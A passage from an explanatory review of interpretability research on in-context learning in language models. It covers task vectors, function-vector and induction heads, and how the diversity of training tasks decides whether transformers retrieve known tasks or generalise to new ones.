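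But they also found that models with large enough word vectors succeeded even with at most one pair per sentence, if some of the other words in the sentences occurred more often with one relation than with the other. These shared words evidently connected the capitals indirectly. Vasudeva and colleagues' filler also differed between relations, but their transformer still failed, so having one subject per text may not fully explain the failure. The two studies differ in too many ways to show what else mattered.

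In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched real text for pairs of phrases that follow a similar template within the same passage. They counted two phrases as parallel if training a model on one improved its prediction of the other. They then continued pretraining GPT-2 models on text in which they had replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. In-context accuracy was 51% lower than in models trained on intact text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by only 2%.

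This shows that the ability depends on such patterns, but it does not show how a model would develop if it had never seen them. The random replacements taught the models that a pattern in the text would break off, which is harsher than leaving the patterns out. Chen and colleagues tested skills such as changing verb forms and copying words, not the recall of facts about countries.

Vasudeva and colleagues' fine-tuning on short filler makes the explanation more plausible. Those texts resemble a paragraph that briefly gives the capital of Japan, then those of Kenya and Peru, and they were enough to make the model complete bare lists. Web text would therefore not need to contain many lists with arrows. It is still a conjecture that large models gained the ability from such passages. Model size, the number of relations and the variety of wording could all contribute. A direct test would mix texts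 about several subjects into the toy model's pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. Vasudeva and colleagues list this among the questions their data could help answer.

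## How large language models represent the chosen relation

Unlike the small transformers, a large pretrained model has no designed memory, so researchers can't read off where it encodes the relation. They can still test for an encoding by copying activations from one prompt to another. If an activation from a prompt with demonstrations makes the model perform the task on a prompt without them, researchers call it a task vector. This definition doesn't specify what the vector contains.

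### Moving an activation between prompts

Suppose a model processes this prompt:

> Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, France →

An experimenter gives the model a prompt with demonstrations and records the residual stream at the last arrow after one of the middle layers. The experimenter then gives the model only "Kenya →" and replaces the arrow's vector after the same layer with the recorded one. The remaining layers run as usual. If the model answers "Nairobi", the recorded vector must have carried the information that the task was to name a capital, because the second prompt contains no demonstrations.

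France is a dummy query. If the first prompt had ended with Kenya, the vector might already have contained Nairobi, and the test would only show that an answer can be copied. The experimenter also has to check how the model completes the bare prompt. In an example from the forum post *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs*, Llama 2 completes "France ->" with "Italy", as though it were continuing a list of countries.

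In a stricter test, the experimenter takes the vector from a currency prompt that ends with France and inserts it into a capital prompt that ends with Kenya. Three answers would be informative:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| shilling | The later layers follow the inserted vector |
| Nairobi | The later layers get the relation from the demonstrations again |
| euro | The vector carries the answer for France, not the relation |

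### Capitals in seven early models

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues ran the basic test on seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using 18 simple tasks that included country to capital. For each model they tried every layer on separate data and kept the best one, which was always at a similar intermediate depth. This makes sense if the model uses some layers to collect the relation at the arrow and others to retrieve the capital. The table shows the models' accuracy on capitals.

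| Model | With demonstrations | With inserted vector only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Without demonstrations or a vector, LLaMA 7B got 28% of the capitals right and LLaMA 13B got 17%. Across all 18 tasks, the models were about 80% to 90% as accurate with the vectors as with demonstrations. The largest LLaMA and Pythia models lost the most accuracy on capitals, so a bigger model doesn't necessarily compress this relation more completely into a single activation.

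Hendel and colleagues tested conflicting tasks using three pairs of tasks that share their inputs, though none paired capitals with currencies. In one pair, the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense, while the inserted vector came from a prompt that turned them into the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For the other two pairs, it followed the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but evidently they mostly did not use them to recover the original task.

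To see what the vectors contain, the researchers converted them directly into probabilities for the next token, as a model does after its last layer. For capitals in LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens included "Paris", "Madrid", "cities" and "capital", a word that had not appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the top 20 were all single letters or common words such as "the" and "in". The same vector still produced the right capital more than half of the time, so a task vector can work without being readable in this way.

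### The heads that carry the relation

The hidden state at an arrow encodes the task along with other information, such as the format. Todd and colleagues tried to isolate the task information by finding the attention heads that supply it. They averaged each head's output over prompts with correctly paired examples, inserted that average into a prompt with shuffled answers, and scored the head by how far this restored the right answer.

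No single head restored much of the right answer's probability. In GPT-J, the most influential head raised it by about 0.05 on average. Todd and colleagues therefore used a group of heads, those with the largest average effect across tasks. They took 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, these heads attended mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, such as Tokyo and Lima.

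Todd and colleagues summed these heads' average outputs and added the resulting vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, rather than replacing what was there. On the six tasks from their test of shuffled answers, this raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. On the capitals task alone, GPT-J reached 83.2%.

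The capital vector also worked in ordinary sentences, which look very different from the prompts it came from. The table shows how often GPT-J mentioned the right capital within ten tokens.

| Text before the completion | Without vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of years ago I visited [country], and | 3.9% | 56.7% |
| If you ever travel to [country], you have to visit | 23.2% | 70.4% |
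| When you think of [country], | 7.4% | 72.4% |

With the vector in place, for example, GPT-J continued the sentence about a visit to Mongolia with "Ulaanbaatar". But every capital in the completions the paper prints for this relation, including Ulaanbaatar, is also its country's largest city, so these examples don't rule out that the vector represents "largest city of" rather than "capital of".

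### What the vector adds to the computation

The simplest explanation would be that the vector makes all city names more probable and the word "Kenya" then favours Nairobi among them. The relation head in small transformers works much like this. GPT-J's capital vector does decode to the city names Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. Its currency vector decodes to "Japanese", "Chinese", "Arabic", "Russian" and "American", perhaps because the full name of a currency often starts with a nationality.

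Todd and colleagues tested this explanation by constructing new vectors that decode to nearly the same probabilities as the originals. For capitals, a vector that matched the top 100 words reached 58.1% and one that matched the entire vocabulary reached 29.0%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The two lower figures varied a lot between runs, so the difference between them may not mean much. Promoting city names seems to account for only part of the effect on capitals. For antonyms, matching the top 100 words gave 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

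Antonyms also rule out a related idea, that the vector is a fixed step from one word's vector to another's. Suppose that adding v to the vector for "big" gave "small". Since "big" is also the antonym of "small", adding v again would have to lead back:

big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0

One antonym vector worked in both directions, even though only a step of zero would satisfy both equations. The later layers must therefore do something more complicated with the vector. Consistent with this, the vectors had almost no effect when Todd and colleagues added them late in the network. In Llama 2 70B, the effect dropped sharply after layer 48 of 80, presumably because too few layers remained to compute the answer.

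Task vectors can sometimes be combined. Given a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to name the capital of the last country. Todd and colleagues built a vector for it from three others:

v(last capital) = v(copy last) + v(first capital) − v(copy first)

| Model | Ten examples | Vector from examples of the task | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
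| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In GPT-J and Llama 2 70B, the combined vector did better than prompting with ten examples, which suggests that the encoding has separable parts for which country to use and what to say about it. Llama 2 13B did poorly, which shows that this structure isn't dependable. The method also failed at translating the last word of a list into French, where no model scored above 0.17 with the combined vector.

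### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before this work, the leading explanation of in-context learning was a different type of attention head, the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. For example, after the sequence A B, it predicts B when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying, and in large models as well as small ones.

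Literal copying can't complete the country prompt, because Nairobi is not in it. An induction head at the last arrow would look back at the tokens that followed the earlier arrows, Tokyo and Lima, and promote those tokens themselves. Function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues selected, look at the same places but pass on something like "is a capital". Three of GPT-J's ten function-vector heads also behaved as induction heads on random text.

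In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how strongly the head attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. To score a head as a function-vector head, they used Todd and colleagues' measure. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, as function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

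This correlation matters because removing induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which represent the task. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads, accuracy on prompts with ten examples fell by more than when they disabled random heads. When they did this but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy fell about as much as it did for random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads. The two types of head had about the same effect in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

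Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to how in-context learning is defined. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though less clearly in larger ones. A model can predict the 500th token better because a name or phrase has already appeared, without inferring a relation from pairs.

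The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by their effect on prompts of examples, then tested both types of head on the same kind of prompt. They selected the induction heads by their attention to random tokens, which is much less like the test. They reduced this bias by using different tasks for selection and testing. The result is good evidence that heads that only copy contribute little to tasks like naming capitals, but weaker evidence about tasks whose answers have to come from the prompt.

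The two types of head may also be related in how they develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models first learn to copy the token after a match, and that this helps them learn to extract the task. Accuracy on prompts of examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so copying may at first support the ability to complete these prompts. Researchers could test the speculation by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

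### How demonstrations build the vector

The function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found take the relation from the answers in the prompt, so an earlier step must have put it there. Bakalova and colleagues traced this step in Gemma 2 by cutting the links between positions one group at a time. In the lower half of the network, information moves from each country to its capital and between the demonstrations. In the middle and upper layers, the results move to the last arrow. The function-vector heads mostly belong to this last stage, so the two studies largely describe the same process at different points.

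The table gives the accuracy on capitals after ten demonstrations. For the second row, Bakalova and colleagues cut all links between demonstrations. For the third, they restored only the links between neighbours.

| Links between demonstrations | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Between neighbours only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

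The larger models depended much less on these links, perhaps because they can recognise "capital of" from a single pair. But when the task was to capitalise a word, cutting the links still reduced the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.34.

Bakalova and colleagues also examined what passes through each link in the smallest model. They replaced the information flowing from the capitals to the last arrow with information from other correct pairs, such as France and Paris in place of Japan and Tokyo. Accuracy didn't fall, so the arrow uses the relation rather than the particular cities. The links between countries seem to convey only that the inputs are countries.

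Another result conflicts with accounts based on similarity. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the vectors that determine where the attention heads attend with vectors from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy on capitals stayed at about 0.80. If the model answered for Kenya by using the most similar countries in the prompt, this replacement should have lowered accuracy. Bakalova and colleagues contrast their result with a circuit that Cho and colleagues proposed for text classification, in which the model attends to the labels of examples similar to the query and copies them. Gao and Gao found a circuit of that kind for their "foo" and "bar" labels.

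These findings need not contradict each other, because a model can copy a classification label from the prompt but cannot copy Kenya's capital, which does not appear there. Bakalova and colleagues accept that a model may use different circuits for the two kinds of task, and that task vectors may matter little for some classification tasks.

A demonstration could also help by removing information. The vector for "Kenya" may already make Nairobi, shilling and Swahili somewhat probable, and demonstrations of capitals might suppress shilling and Swahili rather than promote Nairobi. Among a fixed set of candidates, the model's output can't be used to tell which happened, because adding 3 to Nairobi's score has the same effect as subtracting 3 from all the other scores. Inserting a task vector can't distinguish them either, since a vector can suppress directions in the residual stream as well as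 strengthen them. An experimenter would have to check whether Kenya's currency becomes harder to read from the activations with more demonstrations of capitals.

### How the encoding develops in training

A vector for "capital of" is useful only if earlier layers produce it and later layers respond to it. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied how a model learns to do both. They trained a 12-layer transformer on lists of 16 numbers, with each list followed by a weighted sum of four of its numbers plus noise. The four numbers always came from one of four fixed groups of positions. The group was the latent task, and the weights also changed from prompt to prompt.

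A model that has identified the group needs only about four examples to work out the weights, compared with up to 16 for one that has not. Early in training, the transformer's errors resembled those of a method that considers all 16 positions, and its internal representations of the four groups overlapped. Then the representation of one group separated from the rest, and the model switched to the method that needs fewer examples, but only for that group. The other three groups followed later, and in each case the representation separated and the method changed at about the same time.

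Inserting activations confirmed the connection. While three of the groups still shared a representation, swapping their average activations with one another barely changed the error, but inserting the separate group's average activation raised it sharply. At the end of training, inserting any mismatched activation increased the error significantly.

The model never fully separated the groups in a variant where they shared some positions. Han and colleagues suggest that models may likewise fail to separate related tasks in natural text. "Capital of" and "largest city of" would be obvious candidates because they often have the same answer.

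They then tested pretrained models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as finding the first noun in a sentence or applying a logical operation to binary numbers. The inputs looked alike across tasks, so the models had to infer the task from how inputs were paired with outputs. Models performed better when their activations separated the tasks more clearly. Fine-tuning the earlier layers improved both separation and performance more than fine-tuning the later ones, which suggests that inferring the task was the main difficulty. However, these tasks require little factual knowledge. If the task were to name an obscure country's capital, the later layers might well be the weaker part.

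### Whether the model normally uses the vector

Inserting a vector that makes a model name capitals shows that the vector is sufficient for the task, but the model may not use that vector to name capitals in an ordinary prompt. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling the function-vector heads damaged performance on ordinary prompts, which suggests that models do rely on these heads. But disabling a head removes everything it does, including anything unrelated to the task vector, so losing the vector may not explain the whole drop in performance.

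The objection applies more strongly to vectors that researchers optimise. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trains task vectors instead of taking them from the model's activations. Training can find a direction that produces the right answers even if demonstrations never produce that direction, so the success of such a vector reveals little about how the model processes a prompt.

*Causality ≠ Invariance*, a 2026 study of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, found that the attention heads that represent a relation most consistently are largely different from those that most affect the answer. It covers seven relations, such as antonym and cause to effect, but none about countries. The researchers ranked the heads by their effect on the answer, as Todd and colleagues had done, and separately by how consistently they represented a relation across English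 pairs, pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions. No model had more than four heads in the top 20 of both rankings, and Llama 3.1 70B had none.

The attention heads with the largest effect on the answer were sensitive to the format of the examples. For the same relation, their vectors from open-ended pairs were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors grouped by format rather than by relation. If the same holds for countries, a "capital of" vector taken from a list of pairs like "France → Paris" could differ greatly from one taken from multiple-choice questions.

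The heads that represented a relation consistently could also steer the model towards it, but only if the prompt already contained it. One prompt mixed three pairs of antonyms with two French translations and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B initially gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding the consistent heads' output from English pairs raised this by 49 percentage points, while their output from French pairs raised it by 54 and from multiple-choice questions by 35. In prompts without any examples, adding the output had almost no effect.

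The researchers offer two explanations. The consistent heads may detect the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or the consistent heads may belong to a backup route that the model rarely needs. The second explanation is plausible because both sets of heads lie in similar layers and replacing the output of the consistent heads did not restore the answers on corrupted prompts. In either case, finding "capital of" in a model's activations does not show that the model is about to name a capital.

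### Disagreements between extraction methods

Results also depend on how researchers extract the vector. With GPT-J, Hendel and colleagues replaced the arrow token's state at the best layer and kept most of the accuracy. Todd and colleagues added an average state of the last token at a fixed layer and reached only 9.5% accuracy without examples, compared with 57.5% when they added the summed outputs of selected attention heads. The two studies used different tasks and formats, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that "the activation at the last token" doesn't fully specify a method.

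Even researchers who use the same method make different choices. Todd and colleagues summed 20 heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whereas *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* summed 100 when reproducing their method on the same model. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that this variety calls for a direct measure of a vector's quality. Other work plays down the differences, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) calls both Hendel and colleagues' vectors and Todd and colleagues' vectors "function vectors".

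### Tasks that one vector does not capture

Task vectors work unevenly even on simple tasks. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues' vectors had little effect on synonyms, sentiment, changing a word's first letter to lower case, or matching athletes with their sports, although the model could do these tasks from examples. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish with 0.76 accuracy after examples but only 0.26 with the inserted vector. Both studies scored a single token of each answer, so they provide little evidence about tasks with longer outputs.

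A model can learn a task without forming a separate vector for it. Han and colleagues trained a transformer on several kinds of regression and found that it performed three of them well even though its representations of those three overlapped heavily. The model seems to have used the same procedure for each, and disabling attention heads one at a time supported this. If one procedure works for every task, the model can perform them all without representing which one it is doing.

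Other tasks may be too complicated for a single summary. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the usual methods fail on an artificial language of nested brackets. To predict which bracket must close next, a model has to track every bracket still open, so a compact description of the sequence is not enough.

Arbitrary pairings could pose a similar problem. Suppose a prompt assigns an invented word to each of 30 countries and then repeats one of the countries as the query. The relation is just the list of pairs, so a vector would have to store all 30. The model could more easily find the country's earlier occurrence in the prompt and copy the word that followed it, as an induction head does. A task vector suits "capital of" much better because the pairs are already in the model's weights and the prompt only has to indicate which set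 to use.

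## How training data shape task retrieval and generalisation

A model's training data affect which relations it can retrieve from its weights and which it has to work out from the prompt. In retrieval, the model estimates how likely each training task is given the prompt and bases its answer on the likely ones. In generalisation, it uses the prompt alone to fit a task that was not in its training data. This distinction resembles the one between task recognition and task learning. It is exact in small models trained on a known list of tasks, because an experimenter can calculate what each strategy would predict and check which one the model follows.

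### Three dice and a fourth

Suppose a model has trained only on rolls of three biased dice. The first die lands on 1 half the time, the second on 2 and the third on 3. Each die's other five faces come up a tenth of the time each. The model then receives rolls of a fourth die, which lands on 6 half the time.

To predict the next roll by retrieval, a model computes the task posterior over the three known dice and averages their probabilities with those weights. Each one in the sequence multiplies the odds of the first die over each of the others by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Twos and threes do the same for their own dice, and the other faces leave the odds unchanged. To generalise, a model can start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

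p(face) = (number of times the face has come up + 1) / (number of rolls + 6)

| Rolls so far | Next roll | Retrieval | Generalisation | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First die: 3 ones, 1 two, 1 four | one | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Fourth die: 10 sixes, 3 ones, 2 twos, 1 three, 2 fours, 2 fives | one | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The same 20 rolls of the fourth die | six | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

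After five rolls of the first die, the odds of the three dice are 125:5:1, and retrieval comes much closer to the truth, because five rolls are enough to tell three known dice apart but too few to estimate six probabilities. More rolls of the fourth die don't help retrieval, because all three known dice give a six a probability of 0.1, and so does every average of them. In the 20 rolls, a one also happens to come up one more time than a two, which is enough for a retrieving model to give the first die a probability of 81%.

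Both strategies follow Bayes' rule. They differ in the prior, which covers only three dice for retrieval and all possible dice for generalisation.

### The diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, showed that task diversity, the number of different tasks in the training data, can determine which strategy a transformer learns. Each task is a list of weights w. The prompt contains inputs x with outputs y = w·x plus noise, and the model has to predict the output for one more input.

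There are two ideal predictors here too. The retrieving one averages the training tasks, giving each a weight of

p(wᵢ | examples) ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising one is ridge regression, which ignores the list of training tasks and picks the w that minimises

(sum of squared errors) + σ² · (sum of squared weights)

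This is the Bayesian answer if w could be any list of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely tracked those of the retrieving predictor. It did as well as possible on the tasks it had trained on but could not solve new ones. When trained on far more tasks, it also solved new ones. In a smaller version of the model, this change came at about 2^11.5 (roughly 2,900) tasks. Beyond that point, its learning curves resembled those of a model trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

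The retrieving predictor is optimal for a finite list of training tasks, so a model that departs from it loses some accuracy on those tasks. Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" in their title to describe such a model with respect to that list. A model that matches ridge regression still follows Bayes' rule under a broader prior that its training data did not strictly justify.

The change could have come from the number of tasks or from the amount of data for each, because the experiment varied both together. Training always used 500,000 batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all. With 64 tasks, each one appeared about two million times, and with more tasks, each appeared less often.

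### More tasks or less data for each

Yan, Yang and Zhong's *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* separates task retrieval from generalisation. The tasks in this test are Markov chains, in which the current symbol sets the probabilities of the next one. Three common chains supply 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare chains share the other 10%. The score below is the logarithm of the ratio between the predictions' distance from ideal retrieval and their distance from ideal generalisation, so negative values mean the predictions are closer to ideal retrieval.

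| Number of rare chains | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare chains share 10% of the data | −4.15 | −2.99 | −1.45 | +0.90 |
| Constant amount of data per rare chain | −1.28 | −1.63 | −1.45 | −0.56 |

When each rare chain kept its share of the data, the model continued to retrieve. Network size had a weaker effect. Widening the hidden state from 32 to 512 dimensions raised the threshold from about 32 rare chains to about 390 but did not remove it.

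Yan, Yang and Zhong conclude that the shrinking data per task drives the transition, not the number of tasks. The evidence falls slightly short of this conclusion, because even with constant data per chain, the score moved towards zero at 256 chains. They could not run the same test with 1,024 chains, which would have needed more than the whole training set. The closest possible run gave each chain half as much data, and that model generalised, with a score of +1.75.

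### Why models switch strategy

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, explain such transitions as a competition between algorithms within one network. They trained transformers on finite sets of Markov chains and identified four algorithms, two that retrieve and two that generalise. In each pair, one algorithm uses only how often each symbol occurs, and the other uses which symbol follows which. The model's behaviour is a mixture of the four, and the number of chains, the length of training and the length of the context affect which one dominates.

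*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes that whether a network retrieves or generalises depends on a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Retrieval predicts the training sequences better, but it requires storing every task, so its complexity grows with task diversity while that of generalisation stays the same. If training favours simple solutions at first, a network trained on many tasks will generalise until retrieval's accumulated advantage in accuracy outweighs the added complexity of storing them. On this account, the later switch to retrieval should take disproportionately longer as tasks are added.

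Measurements by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, fit both accounts and add a second threshold. They trained two-layer transformers on chains of ten symbols. Early on, nearly all the networks predicted from symbol frequencies alone, and what came next depended on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
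| Below about 94 | The network learns to retrieve and never generalises well |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | The network generalises first and later switches to retrieval |
| Above about 7,000 | The network generalises and continues to do so |

The lower threshold comes from competition between a circuit that generalises and one that memorises. Networks take the same time to learn to generalise however many chains there are, but they memorise more slowly as chains are added. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, which leaves the other with little gradient to learn from. Near 94 chains, whether a network generalised depended on its random initialisation. Of 64 networks, some generalised early and others never did within 50,000 steps. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of the generalising circuit roughly doubled the threshold,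 and speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised it about tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage. Gibson, Cui and Reddy did not observe it directly. They measured how long networks generalised before they began to retrieve, and found that for K chains this time grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

so on this curve a network with 6,300 chains would take 25 times as long as one with 3,500. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that a network had memorised, put the limit at about 5,000. In a stripped-down model, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a task vector into predictions lowered the limit tenfold.

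These numbers will not hold for every transformer, but they show that a single test at the end of training can mislead, because a network between the two thresholds may generalise when tested and lose that ability with more training. Raventós and colleagues saw little sign of this when they extended training from 500,000 to two million steps. But in related Markov experiments by Yan, Yang and Zhong, extending training from 30,000 to 100,000 steps meant that networks needed about 2.3 times as many training tasks to switch from retrieval to generalisation.

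### The hidden state as a weighted average

The predictions of a retrieving model are a weighted average over tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong asked whether its hidden state, the residual stream at a given layer, is one as well. They trained transformers on three dice, three regressions or three Markov chains and tested the formula

h ≈ average state + Σ over tasks k of βₖ · θₖ + vector for the current token

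Here θₖ is the task vector of task k, the network's average hidden state on long sequences from that task minus the average over all tasks. The weights βₖ are at least zero and sum to one. For the 20 rolls of the fourth die above, a retrieving network that fits the formula should have weights of about 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03 on its three task vectors.

The weights tracked the task posterior closely in all three experiments. In a middle layer of the Markov network, the largest weight and the largest posterior probability belonged to the same task at every position tested. A regression from the weights to the posterior had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98. When the researchers replaced the task vectors with random ones of the same length, the largest weight and largest probability matched at only 72% of positions, and the R² fell to 0.16. The formula's fit to the hidden state is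 less informative. Its R² was 0.90 with the real task vectors but still 0.58 with random ones, presumably because the other two terms account for much of the hidden state. The formula also fitted poorly in the last layers of the Markov network, where the hidden state mostly encodes the next symbol.

Yan, Yang and Zhong then set the task weights by hand. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, should produce output that matches a mixture of the three tasks in those proportions. The average KL divergence from the target mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

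Two comparisons on the Markov network strengthen this conclusion. Steering with the full mixture of task vectors left a divergence of 0.06. Swapping two of the vectors left 0.14, although the three still spanned the same plane, so each vector represents its own task. Steering towards only the most probable task left 0.09. These networks "select" a task by giving each one a weight, and later layers use all the weights.

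### Separate directions for new tasks

A fourth die has no task vector, and an average of the other three cannot describe it. Because the weights sum to one, three task vectors leave only two degrees of freedom, while the probabilities of a six-sided die have five. Yan, Yang and Zhong turned this into a theorem. If a model predicts new tasks accurately, some of its hidden states must lie at a distance from the space of task vectors of at least

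(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1)

In this bound, d is the number of ways in which the tasks can vary (five for dice) and k is the dimension of the task-vector space (two). δ is the prediction error, and L measures how sharply the output can change with the hidden state. The constants c and C depend on the tasks and the network. When d is much larger than k, the last term nearly vanishes and the model's hidden state has to leave the task-vector space, though the theorem doesn't determine the direction.

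The researchers trained networks on three common tasks and up to 1,024 rare ones. At high task diversity, the hidden states for entirely new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the common tasks' vectors. Random directions in a 128-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so this result alone proves little. The researchers therefore tracked the directions that mattered most for new tasks during training. In the Markov network, these directions initially overlapped with the common tasks' vectors five to nine times as much as expected by chance. The overlap fell to chance level as the network learned to generalise.

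The strongest evidence comes from removing each set of directions in turn. The table shows what share of the benefit from context the network lost each time, averaged over middle layers.

| Experiment | Task vectors suppressed: common tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: common tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
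| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Losses can exceed 100% because the intervention subtracted more than the component itself, which pushed the network in the wrong direction. Suppressing random directions instead caused losses of about 2% to 3%. Each targeted intervention damaged one ability and mostly spared the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. This is good evidence that one network can contain both strategies and run them largely separately.

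The researchers found the "other directions" by searching for those whose removal most harmed performance on rare tasks. They searched only among directions perpendicular to the task vectors, so the table can't show that the perpendicular arrangement arises by itself. The evidence for that comes from the comparison across training, which used an unrestricted search. The researchers also chose the layers partly by looking at the effects, but a repeat on dice and Markov chains with the layers fixed beforehand gave the same pattern.

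These directions encode running statistics of the prompt. In the last layer of the dice network, the frequencies of the faces seen so far explained 88% of the variation along these directions. The separation is incomplete because the part of a new task's hidden state that lies in the task-vector space also indicates which common tasks the new task resembles.

### Two circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced how the two strategies work step by step. Their retrieval circuit, which they call a task recognition head, turns each neighbouring pair of symbols into a vector λ and averages the vectors over the sequence:

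φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

A later MLP layer predicts the next symbol from the current symbol and φ, the average of λ's outputs. The function λ has to be nonlinear, because averaging a linear function would preserve only how often each symbol occurs, not which symbols follow which. The average φ serves as the task vector. Copying it from a sequence generated by chain B into one generated by chain A made the network predict according to chain B.

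The generalising circuit is a form of induction head that averages the symbols following earlier occurrences of the current symbol. The resulting statistic also dominates the "other directions" late in Yan, Yang and Zhong's Markov network, so the two studies may well describe the same mechanism. However, the studies used networks of different depths, and nobody has traced the circuit in the deeper one.

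An induction head needs two parts that are of little use alone. One attention layer must copy each symbol to the next position (with strength δ), and another must look for positions where the copied symbol matches the current one (with strength β). With both at zero, most of the possible gain depends on the product βδ, so training starts near a saddle point, much as in Huang and colleagues' model of recall. Gibson, Cui and Reddy calculated two small biases that lead the network away from it:

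dβ/dt ≈ I · H_N / 3N and dδ/dt ≈ F / 3N

N is the length of the sequences and H_N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like log N. F measures how much more often than chance a chain returns to the symbol it had two steps earlier, and is about 0.08 for the chains studied. I is another positive property of the chains. The equations predict a waiting time proportional to N/log N before the circuit forms. Simulations with plain gradient descent matched this prediction, but the theory doesn't cover more elaborate optimisers.

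The task recognition head can also generalise. The stripped-down model predicted new chains almost perfectly without an induction head when its task vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and the training chains were diverse enough. Finding a task vector in a model therefore does not prove that the model is retrieving a task from training.

### Twelve pretrained models

Yan, Yang and Zhong looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 familiar tasks, including country to capital, and paired each with an unnatural variant, such as repeating the input word or spelling the answer backwards. After 20 demonstrations, they measured how much of the hidden state the 12 task vectors explained.

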